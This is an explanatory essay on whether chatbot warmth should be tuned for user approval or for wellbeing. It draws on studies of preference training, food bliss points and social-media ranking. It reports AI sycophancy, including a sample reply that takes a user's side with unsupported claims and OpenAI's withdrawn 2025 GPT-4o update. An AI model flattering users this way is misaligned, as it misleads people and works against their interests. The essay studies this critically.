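# Tuning AI Warmth for User Preference or for User Wellbeing

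## How chatbot warmth is tuned and what it is tuned for

A chatbot's warmth is the friendliness, empathy and personal interest in its wording. Developers can raise or lower it while they train the language model that produces the chatbot's answers, and they can change it afterwards through written instructions. They adjust it often. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year. *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company also adjusted the tone of a later model in June 2026. Developers mostly judge such changes by what users like, rate highly or come back to. But people also bring chatbots their loneliness, quarrels and hard decisions, and for those uses it matters whether the warmth they prefer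 also does them good over weeks and months.

Suppose a user says a close friend hasn't answered her messages for two weeks and asks whether the friend is angry with her. A cool answer might be: "People stop replying for many reasons, including work, illness and conflict. Send one short message asking whether everything is all right." A warm answer can give the same advice: "Two weeks is a long time to wait for someone you care about, and I'm sorry. It could be work, illness or a quarrel, and you can't tell which from her silence. A short message asking if she's all right might settle it." A sycophantic answer takes the user's side: "You've been a wonderful friend and she is obviously ignoring you. You deserve better, so stop chasing her."

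The cool and warm answers differ only in tone. The sycophantic one adds a claim about the friend that nobody in the conversation can support. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. It does not require warmth. The reply "Your reading is correct. She is ignoring you" is cold and just as sycophantic. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve long-term wellbeing, makes the same distinction between empathic support and endorsement.

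OpenAI treats warmth as tone in ChatGPT's settings. Users have been able to choose more or less of it since December 2025, when Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* covered the launch. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the "less" setting keeps an answer's length and completeness and makes the tone emotionally neutral. In OpenAI's example, which gives tips for a job interview, the warm version opens with "You've got this", while the neutral one goes straight to the preparation. But the content also differs a little, since only the neutral version mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics.

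A stronger form of warmth is relationship-seeking behaviour, in which the chatbot shows a personality, claims feelings or experiences, and invests in a bond with the user. It might also tell the worried user that it knows how it feels to be left waiting, and that it will always be there for her. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes humour, simulated emotion and gradual self-disclosure in its definition of this behaviour.

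### From example answers to release

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue any passage it receives. Developers then train it on example answers written by people or older models. This is the first step that deliberately shapes its tone, because a model trained on kindly worded examples tends to produce kindly worded answers. Users haven't reacted to any answers yet, so the only standard is the writers' idea of a good reply.

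Next, raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their choice is a form of approval, which here means a person's judgment of a response or conversation at the time, given through a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between answers. Approval covers a single exchange or session. Someone comparing the replies about the silent friend would choose before anyone knew why she was silent.

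Raters cannot judge every answer, so developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer *a* a score *r(a)*. A common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b*:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If raters pick the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the formula scores the warmer answer about 0.4 higher. A mild majority preference thus becomes a consistent bonus for warmth, and the 40% of choices that favored the cooler answer only make that bonus smaller.

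In reinforcement learning, the chatbot model then writes answers to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score that training increases is called the reward signal, and large developers combine several such signals. OpenAI considers correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answers. Developers can also include ordinary users' reactions at this stage. OpenAI did this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy.

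In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used a million examples to train a model to predict which Meta AI chatbot responses users would mark with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with the same weights on helpfulness and safety and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test, the versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 drew 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0. Their tone became more "positive and bubbly", and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%.

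Only about one message in a thousand initially received a heart, so the 28% rise means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The reactions of a small number of expressive users, in particular kinds of conversation, set the chatbot's tone for everyone else.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for their link with engagement, meaning user behavior such as messages sent, minutes spent and days returned. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active between days 8 and 14. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy a chatbot may give more hearts. People also often leave a heart as they sign off, and the version trained most heavily on hearts said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, compared with 0.72% for the version trained without them. Both heart-trained versions asked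 about half as many follow-up questions as the version without. Training for approval can therefore cut conversations short, which works against a developer's efforts to increase engagement.

After training, developers can change the model's tone through the system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt gathers no feedback, but changes to it take effect quickly. OpenAI used it on a Sunday night to tone down the April 2025 update, while fully restoring the older model took about another day.

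The last step before a wide release is usually an A/B test, in which the developer gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns, so both approval and engagement count. Users give ratings and choose between answers during the conversation, while usage data builds up over days. The longest window Han and colleagues report is two weeks, and the usage data at the end of it shows only whether the user is still using the chatbot.

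Anderson and colleagues give commercial goals such as retention as one reason developers tune chatbots on immediate ratings rather than later outcomes. Outcomes are also hard to use because they arrive late, few users report them, and nothing shows which of several hundred replies made the difference. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable thing to tell her once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even though every one of those replies might have earned a good rating. They accept immediate preference as a sensible target for coding or summarising, where the user can usually see straight away whether the answer worked.

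### What counts as wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, considered here over weeks or longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families, and researchers would collect different data depending on which they used.

If wellbeing is pleasure minus pain, the right measure is mood, sampled often and added up over time. If it is the satisfaction of desires, a user's choices look like good evidence, and user approval is close to being the goal itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged this second view with the case of a free, addictive drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Someone who takes it satisfies one more desire each day but gains nothing. Desire theorists have responded by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would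 want if they knew the facts. This suggests measuring things like progress on a person's own goals and later regret.

The third family of theories holds that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. On this view, a researcher should find out whether the worried user still has her friend, no matter how content she feels with the chatbot.

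Studies of chatbots mostly use short questionnaires:

- The WHO-5, which WHO (2024) publishes, asks how often in the past two weeks five statements were true, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits", and yields a score from 0 to 100, with scores below 50 suggesting poor wellbeing.
- The UCLA loneliness scale has a full version of 20 items and a short one of eight, and the short form, as *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)* describes it, includes items like "I feel left out" and correlates at 0.91 with the full scale.
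- The PHQ-2 asks about low mood and loss of interest, and the GAD-2 about nervousness and uncontrollable worry; Hlynsson and Carlbring (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical utility of the PHQ-2 and GAD-2*, give each a range of 0 to 6, with 3 or more as the sign of a likely disorder.

Kirk and colleagues used the WHO-5, the eight-item loneliness scale, a combined depression and anxiety form, and the Lubben-6, which measures contact with family and friends. The Lubben-6 comes closest to measuring wellbeing as the third family of theories defines it, while the other three measure how people feel. None of the four would show that a user had followed bad advice and not yet realized it was bad.

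### Liking and wanting

Approval and engagement can also differ within one person, and research on addiction offers an explanation. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The idea came from experiments on rats. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two reward-related brain regions never ate or drank of their own accord, but they still showed the normal facial signs of pleasure when a sweet solution reached their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder but did not make them like it more.

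Robinson and Berridge also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a very weak dose of cocaine. The users felt nothing from either and called both worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often.

According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more reactive in vulnerable people, so wanting grows while liking stays level or falls. Vulnerability matters a good deal, since even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40% become addicted. Kirk and colleagues apply the distinction between wanting and liking to chatbots. They treat ratings of how likeable and engaging a conversation was as liking, and sadness when the conversations end as a sign of wanting. This analogy concerns behaviour and self-report, not dopamine. It is still useful because a thumbs-up is closer to liking, while a daily return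 is closer to wanting. A developer who tracks only return visits could mistake increased wanting for greater satisfaction.

### Approval and wellbeing as two curves

Let *w* stand for the level of warmth, from 0 for a plain tone to 1 for the most effusive. Let *A(w)* be average approval at that level, and *W(w)* the average wellbeing, some weeks later, of people who have used a chatbot with that setting. A developer who tunes for approval picks the warmth at which *A* peaks, *w\**. The cost of doing so is the gap between the best wellbeing on offer and the wellbeing users actually get:

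loss = max W(w) − W(w\*)

Suppose, as an invented example, that user approval at warmth w is A(w) = 1 − (w − 0.5)² and user wellbeing is W(w) = 1 − (w − 0.2)². A developer who tunes for approval chooses w = 0.5, where approval peaks. Wellbeing peaks at 1 when w = 0.2, but at w = 0.5 it is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, a loss of 0.09.

Moving to 0.2 would lower approval by 0.09, and a developer who saw only the approval figures would reject the change. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers approval by only 0.01 and raises wellbeing by 0.05. Any smooth curve is nearly flat at its peak, so a small move away from maximum approval lowers approval very little, but someone has to measure *W* to know which way to move.

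If *W* is flat, wellbeing is the same at every level of warmth, so no wellbeing is lost whichever level the developer chooses. Users may still lose time. If someone spends an extra 20 minutes a day with the chatbot because of the preferred setting, that adds up to more than nine hours over four weeks, and whether it matters depends on what those hours replaced. A flat curve is plausible, since in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a moderate level of relationship-seeking appealed to users most but had no discernible benefit to wellbeing.

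A study that compares the preferred warmth, *w\**, with a plain tone, 0, finds harm if wellbeing is lower at *w\**, no benefit if it is the same, and benefit if it is higher. The invented curve is a case of harm, since W(0) is 0.96 and W(0.5) is 0.91. If wellbeing peaked at 0.3 instead of 0.2, the two figures would swap and the same study would report a benefit. Yet a warmth of 0.3 would have served users better still, which a study with only two settings could not show.

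## Food made to the bliss point

Food companies tuned products to the point where people liked them most, decades before developers tuned chatbots for warmth. Any harm from a popular recipe is also easier to measure than harm from a chatbot's tone, because researchers can track how much people eat and how their weight changes.

The bliss point is the amount of an ingredient, such as sugar, at which tasters' liking is highest. Howard Moskowitz, an American food scientist and market researcher, made the idea famous. In early experiments he described to Retro Report, a documentary news organisation, tasters tried about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and rated each one for how sweet it tasted and how much they liked it. Perceived sweetness keeps rising with more sugar, but liking rises, levels off and then falls, so its curve looks like an upside-down U. *The Extraordinary Science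 of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) quotes Moskowitz as saying "More is not necessarily better" in an account of his later work on Prego pasta sauce.

### Fitting the peak

Suppose tasters try five drinks containing 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14% sugar, and their average liking on a 100-point scale is 43, 62, 68, 66 and 61. These numbers are invented, but the method is standard. A researcher looks for the upside-down U that passes closest to the five points, which here is

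L(s) = 68 + 2(s − 10) − (s − 10)²

where *s* is the percentage of sugar and *L* the predicted liking. The curve misses the five averages by 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1 points, and no other curve of this type has a smaller total of squared misses. Its slope is 2 − 2(s − 10), which reaches zero at s = 11. The bliss point is therefore 11% sugar, with a predicted liking of 69, although nobody tasted a drink of that strength.

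Commercial products have more ingredients to vary. When Cadbury Schweppes wanted a cherry and vanilla version of Dr Pepper, Moskowitz could adjust the cherry and vanilla flavourings and the sweet syrup that gives the drink its basic taste. According to Moss, the project took 61 formulas (31 for the regular drink and 30 for the diet one) and 3,904 tastings in Los Angeles, Dallas, Chicago and Philadelphia.

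That is an average of 64 tastings per formula. If individual ratings of a formula had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average would be 20/√64, or 2.5 points. Two formulas three points apart would be hard to tell apart with 64 tastings each, but a model fitted to all 31 regular formulas uses nearly 2,000 tastings. With three ingredients, the simplest model that has a peak and lets each ingredient's effect depend on the others needs ten coefficients: a constant, three for the ingredients, three for their squares and three for their products in pairs. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Like What You Like*, Moskowitz described a similar model for Vlasic pickles and said the result was "an optimum pickle".

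The peak comes from averaged ratings, so it may suit few of the tasters. If half of them like 8% sugar best and the other half 14%, and their liking falls off equally fast on either side, the average rating peaks at 11%, which is nobody's favourite. A developer who uses pooled ratings to choose one default tone for everyone can likewise end up with a tone that suits few users.

### A sip, a can and a month

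Tasters in these tests take only small samples, but a food becomes less appealing as someone eats it, while other foods keep their appeal. This is called sensory-specific satiety, and it is why a diner who cannot face more pasta still wants dessert. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, an analysis of how processed food interacts with appetite, also describes palatability as changing with monotony and the body's needs.

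A short test can therefore lead researchers to pick the wrong drink. Suppose a sweet cola scores 75 on the first sip and loses three points with each further sip, while a less sweet one starts at 70 and loses one. The sweet cola scores higher for the first three sips and lower from the fourth on. Over 20 sips it averages 46.5, against 60.5 for the less sweet one. A home-use test can detect this, because people take a supply of each drink home and rate it after days or weeks. Such tests cost more and take longer, and the researcher has less control over how people use the product.

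The best-known dispute about sip tests concerns New Coke. In Pepsi's public blind tastings, more people chose Pepsi, the sweeter drink, and Coca-Cola's own blind tests had similar results. In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its cola with a sweeter formula. Customers protested, and within three months the company brought back the old drink as Coca-Cola Classic.

In *Blink*, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell blamed the sip tests, because people tend to prefer the sweeter drink by the sip even if they would prefer the less sweet one over a whole can. Another explanation is that customers were attached to the old brand. Blind tests hide the label, and tasters who say which cup they prefer have not agreed to give up the other drink. The protest fits this explanation better, since customers campaigned to get the old drink back, whereas people who merely tire of a drink usually buy something else. Sales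 rose when Classic appeared, which led some people to suspect that the company had planned the whole episode, but customers' attachment to a drink they had just lost would also explain the rise.

New Coke stayed on sale beside Classic, later under the name Coke II, until 2002, but Classic soon outsold it. That could mean that the sweeter formula became less pleasant over a whole can, or that buyers were loyal to the older name. The sales don't show which, because Coca-Cola changed the taste and withdrew a familiar product at the same time. Chatbot developers face both problems when they replace a model, since a user's choice between two replies doesn't show how she will feel about the hundredth such reply, or whether she would miss the old model.

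### What people eat when they can eat freely

Feeding trials measure a diet's effects on people as well as what they think of it. Most of the recent ones study ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread. These foods are industrial mixtures of food extracts and additives.

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, kept 20 adults on a ward of the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. Each person ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. The researchers matched the meals they served for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, offered about twice as much as each person needed, and told people to eat as much as they wanted. Participants ate an average of 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet (standard error 106). They gained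 an average of 0.9 kg on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other.

Participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. The ratings differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.1. This does not show that the meals were equally pleasant, because a true difference of about 11 points would still be compatible with the data. Participants also gave these ratings after the first bite, on only four days of the trial, so the ratings have the same weakness as a sip test. Ratings of hunger, fullness and satisfaction did not differ significantly either.

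Two physical differences between the diets could explain the extra eating. People ate the ultra-processed meals about 7 grams a minute faster, and the ultra-processed food, excluding drinks, contained nearly twice as many calories per gram. The researchers had matched the calories per gram of whole meals partly by adding drinks with dissolved fibre, but drinks do little to fill people up. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of the same trial, reports that people on the unprocessed diet ate heavier meals but took in fewer calories.

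The trial was short, and the excess shrank as intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, but the gap was still 459 kcal in the final week of each diet. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, a review of the trials, objects that the menus differed in much more than processing (one had ravioli, the other baked cod) and lists palatability among the possible confounders. It also covers a Japanese trial with a gap of 813 kcal a day, but that trial had only nine participants, who spent a week on each diet and knew which one they were eating.

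Both diets in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) were ultra-processed, so processing could not explain a difference in how much people ate. Forty-one adults in the Netherlands spent two weeks on foods with textures that slow eating and two weeks on foods that people eat quickly. The diets had the same calories per gram, and participants liked them equally, rating both about 70 out of 100. They ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, and the gap was still about 310 kcal after adjusting for the fast diet's higher fat content. Body weight did not change significantly on either diet, although participants lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slow one.

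Within both diets, people still tended to eat more of a meal the better they liked it. But adjusting for liking left the gap in intake between the diets almost unchanged, at 365 kcal. A manufacturer could therefore alter how much its customers eat by changing the texture of its products, without any change in liking.

A second NIH trial tests energy density (calories per gram) and hyperpalatability. Researchers define hyperpalatable foods by their proportions of fat, sugar, salt and other ingredients, so a hyperpalatable food does not necessarily get higher ratings. Participants ate each of four diets for a week. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results for 18 people.

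| Diet | Calories from hyperpalatable foods | kcal per gram, without drinks | Extra kcal eaten per day, compared with the minimally processed diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 | – |
| Ultra-processed, dense and hyperpalatable | 74% | 1.95 | about 1,000 |
| Ultra-processed, dense, less hyperpalatable | 56% | 1.90 | about 800 |
| Ultra-processed, less dense, less hyperpalatable | 55% | 1.01 | about 170 or 370 |

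The last figure depends on how one reads Hall's chart, which gives gaps of 1,000, 200, 630 and 170 kcal. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle, to whom Hall sent the slides, describes 630 kcal in *Ultra-processed foods and calories* (2024) as the difference between the ultra-processed diet that was high in both properties and the one that was low in both. That would leave the low one 370 kcal above the minimally processed diet, but then no two diets would be 170 kcal apart. The three smaller gaps add up to 1,000, which suggests that they are steps from one diet to the next: 200 for hyperpalatability, 630 for energy density and 170 for whatever remains. On either reading, energy density accounts for more than twice as much of the excess as hyperpalatability, whose effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

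Again participants reported no significant differences in pleasantness or appetite. They also ate at similar speeds on all four diets, so a large excess doesn't require faster eating. These unpublished results come from 18 of the 36 people then planned. The trial finished in August 2025 with 66 enrolled, according to *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, the registry entry from its sponsor, the US institute NIDDK.

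People's enjoyment did differ in the UPDATE trial, the longest of these studies. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*) delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight adults in England. Participants spent eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one, in random order with a four-week break between them. Both diets followed the UK's healthy eating guidelines, and people could eat as much as they liked. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

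After the trial, participants' overall ratings of the two diets did not differ significantly, but they gave the minimally processed diet lower marks for flavour and for delivery and preparation. Ten people dropped out while on that diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. A company judging the diets by retention would have kept the ultra-processed diet, although people lost less weight on it. However, LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed diet.

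People's control over their cravings also improved more on the minimally processed diet. In Robinson and Berridge's terms, a craving is closer to wanting than to liking, so a diet can affect cravings and liking differently. The Dutch result can be explained without either wanting or liking, because people who eat quickly may simply take in more food before they feel full.

### From overeating to overuse

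In both NIH trials and the Dutch one, people ate hundreds of calories more of food that they did not rate as significantly more pleasant. The trials therefore do not show that people overate because companies had made the food as likeable as possible. None of these researchers ran the direct test, which would compare a recipe at its bliss point with the same recipe made a little less sweet or salty. Liking may still contribute, as the flavour ratings in UPDATE suggest. But a company that had tested the NIH or Dutch diets only for liking would have had little reason to prefer one to another, and would have missed the difference in how much people ate.

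Users can likewise approve of a chatbot that harms them without their approval causing the harm. If warmth harms some users, the reason may not be that they like it too much. A feature that hardly affects ratings, such as how often the chatbot ends a reply with a question, could do more to prolong use, much as texture affected eating in the Dutch trial. The food trials cannot confirm this hypothesis about chatbots.

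Other parts of the comparison are stronger. Choosing between two replies is like a sip test because both record a first reaction to a small sample. Liking can also peak at a middle level of warmth, as it did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. People also use both products repeatedly, so small daily effects can add up. An extra 508 kcal a day, if it lasted, would total about 15,000 kcal in a month.

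But conversation has no equivalent of the calorie. A nutritionist can compare what a person eats with what the body burns, and a lasting excess leads to weight gain. Minutes of chatbot use are easy to count, but no fixed number marks the point where use becomes excessive, because the harm depends on what the person would otherwise have done with the time. Critics who call AI companions social junk food therefore still have to say what counts as too much, and researchers have no agreed measure of it.

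The food trials also needed few participants because each person tried every diet and served as their own comparison. This is harder with chatbots because the first one a person uses may affect how they respond to the second. Even after a four-week break, people in UPDATE lost less weight on whichever diet came second. The researchers think this was partly because people followed the second diet less closely. Someone who has grown attached to a warm chatbot over a month may judge a cooler one by what it lacks, as Coca-Cola's customers judged New Coke in 1985. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving each person only one level of warmth, but they then need many more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

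## Recommender systems that moved from clicks to satisfaction

Social media platforms had to decide what to count as success long before chatbot developers did. They first designed their recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos each user sees, to get clicks, views and likes. Platforms later looked for better signs that users were satisfied, and often settled on whether people kept coming back.

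### How a feed ranks posts

When a user opens her feed, the platform's models estimate how likely she is to like, reply to or share each post it could show her. The ranking program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and shows the posts with the highest totals first. After Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained this formula in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

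The models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, but the company sets the weights and changes them often. In 2023 a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026 it was worth about five. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists roughly 20 points for sharing a post by copying its link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost (the new name for a retweet) and 0.5 for a like.

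Suppose X has to choose between a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's angry post about an election. The probabilities here are invented, but the weights are those from August:

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copied link (20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.19 |
| Angry post | 4% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.26 |

The angry post ranks above the photo, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. If X cut the weight on replies from 5 to 1, the photo would score 0.15 and the angry post 0.10. The photo ranks first whenever the reply weight is below about 2.7.

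The formula also subtracts points based on the predicted chance that a user will mark a post "not interested". Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code, puts this weight at −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 in December in his thread *X AI Algorithm Update*. At the August weight, the photo would rank above the angry post if the user were just 0.2 percentage points more likely to mark the angry post "not interested" than the photo.

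Narayanan welcomed heavy weights on negative feedback because they let people improve their own feeds. He warned against ranking by passive signals, such as pausing over a post, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. X is nonetheless giving passive signals more attention. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

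### Why more use can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that wants to please its users but can see only what they do. It introduces the model with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

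Each user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The model counts the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is an item's average value to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user would have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
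- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them wastes time worth *W*. Adding the phases together gives

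session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Before opening the app, the user forecasts the net value of a session and stays away if it is negative.

Now suppose the platform can change only *p*. Raising it lengthens the second phase, and every extra item there lowers the net value by *W*. Because sessions are getting longer, the platform keeps raising *p* until the net value reaches zero, beyond which the user stays away altogether. The level of moreishness that produces the longest sessions therefore leaves the user with no benefit from them.

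With W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, the first phase lasts five items and is worth 10:

| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tested each step by session length would record success after success and then lose the user without warning.

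Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the platform keeps *p* at 0 and finds content that holds the reflective self's interest for nine items instead of five, the net value rises from 10 to 18. If it reaches nine items by raising *p* to 0.8, the net value falls to 6, even though the session data look the same.

Moreish content is not always bad for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If v = 3 + p in the example above, the net value peaks at about 11.5 when *p* is 0.55, while sessions are longest when *p* is 0.94 and the net value is again zero. Warmth in a chatbot could similarly make a conversation both more useful and harder to end. The best level of warmth would then be above zero but well below the level that maximises use.

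Sessions can also grow at the user's expense even when the content is no more moreish. If the content with the longest sessions is no more moreish than the best content, the extra session length must come from the phase in which the reflective self is interested. The longer sessions then leave the user worse off only if each item is worth less. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

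The model omits the profit motive to show that a well-meaning platform can make the same mistake. Two of its other assumptions may make platforms look less harmful than they are. The first is that users correctly predict their own sessions, so the average visit never leaves them worse off. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep returning even if their visits leave them worse off on average. The second is that past use does not make later content harder to resist, though it might if wanting grows with repetition, as Robinson and Berridge describe for drugs.

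### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people endorse what an engagement ranking selects for them. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline while keeping them hidden. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

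The newest-first set shows what people get from the accounts they chose, without any ranking. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than that set, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets (0.27 SD), but also a little happier (0.12 SD).

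Overall, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest-first ones, by 0.06 SD, but they rated Twitter's selection of political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the newest-first selection. In Twitter's internal A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. A team that looked only at time spent, or only at the average preference across all tweets, would have had no reason to change how it chose political tweets. The same could happen with a chatbot whose tone suits people in most conversations but not when they bring it a quarrel or a hard decision.

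Milli and colleagues then simulated a different ranking. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The resulting timelines were less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and made readers happier.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People had asked for a more pleasant feed, and it was more pleasant partly because they heard less from those who disagreed with them. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem, which suggests that a platform can combine users' preferences with another goal.

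The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They were still giving approval, since they judged each tweet moments after reading it.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X feeds with users' personal values, which are more stable than their reactions to single tweets. In the study, 715 X users completed a questionnaire on 19 values, such as humility and hedonism. Posts from the accounts they followed reflected their values, but X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), people engaged more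 with content they disagreed with, and the ranking treated their reactions as interest. The researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values, though Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that merely echo personal taste.

It is less certain that rankings have lasting effects on people. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. During the 2024 US election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi, one of Epstein's co-authors, and other researchers tested a narrower change, moving only posts that expressed partisan hostility up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days. They reported in *Science* in 2025 that feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point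 scale, becoming warmer when people saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more. The experiment shows that a ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but its main outcome was a political attitude, which could shift without any change in a person's mood or friendships.

### What platforms tried in place of clicks

YouTube, an early case, began to favour watch time over clicks in 2012 because ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. It later asked samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and gave special weight to time spent on videos rated four or five. It also trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers it hadn't asked, much as chatbot developers train a preference model.

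Facebook's best-known change came in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and articles. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company still measured these interactions by counting responses to posts. According to documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. Comments between friends may be a sign of closeness, but people also comment when they are furious. Facebook's own researchers warned that divisive posts did well under the new scoring and that publishers and political parties had begun to tailor their posts to it.

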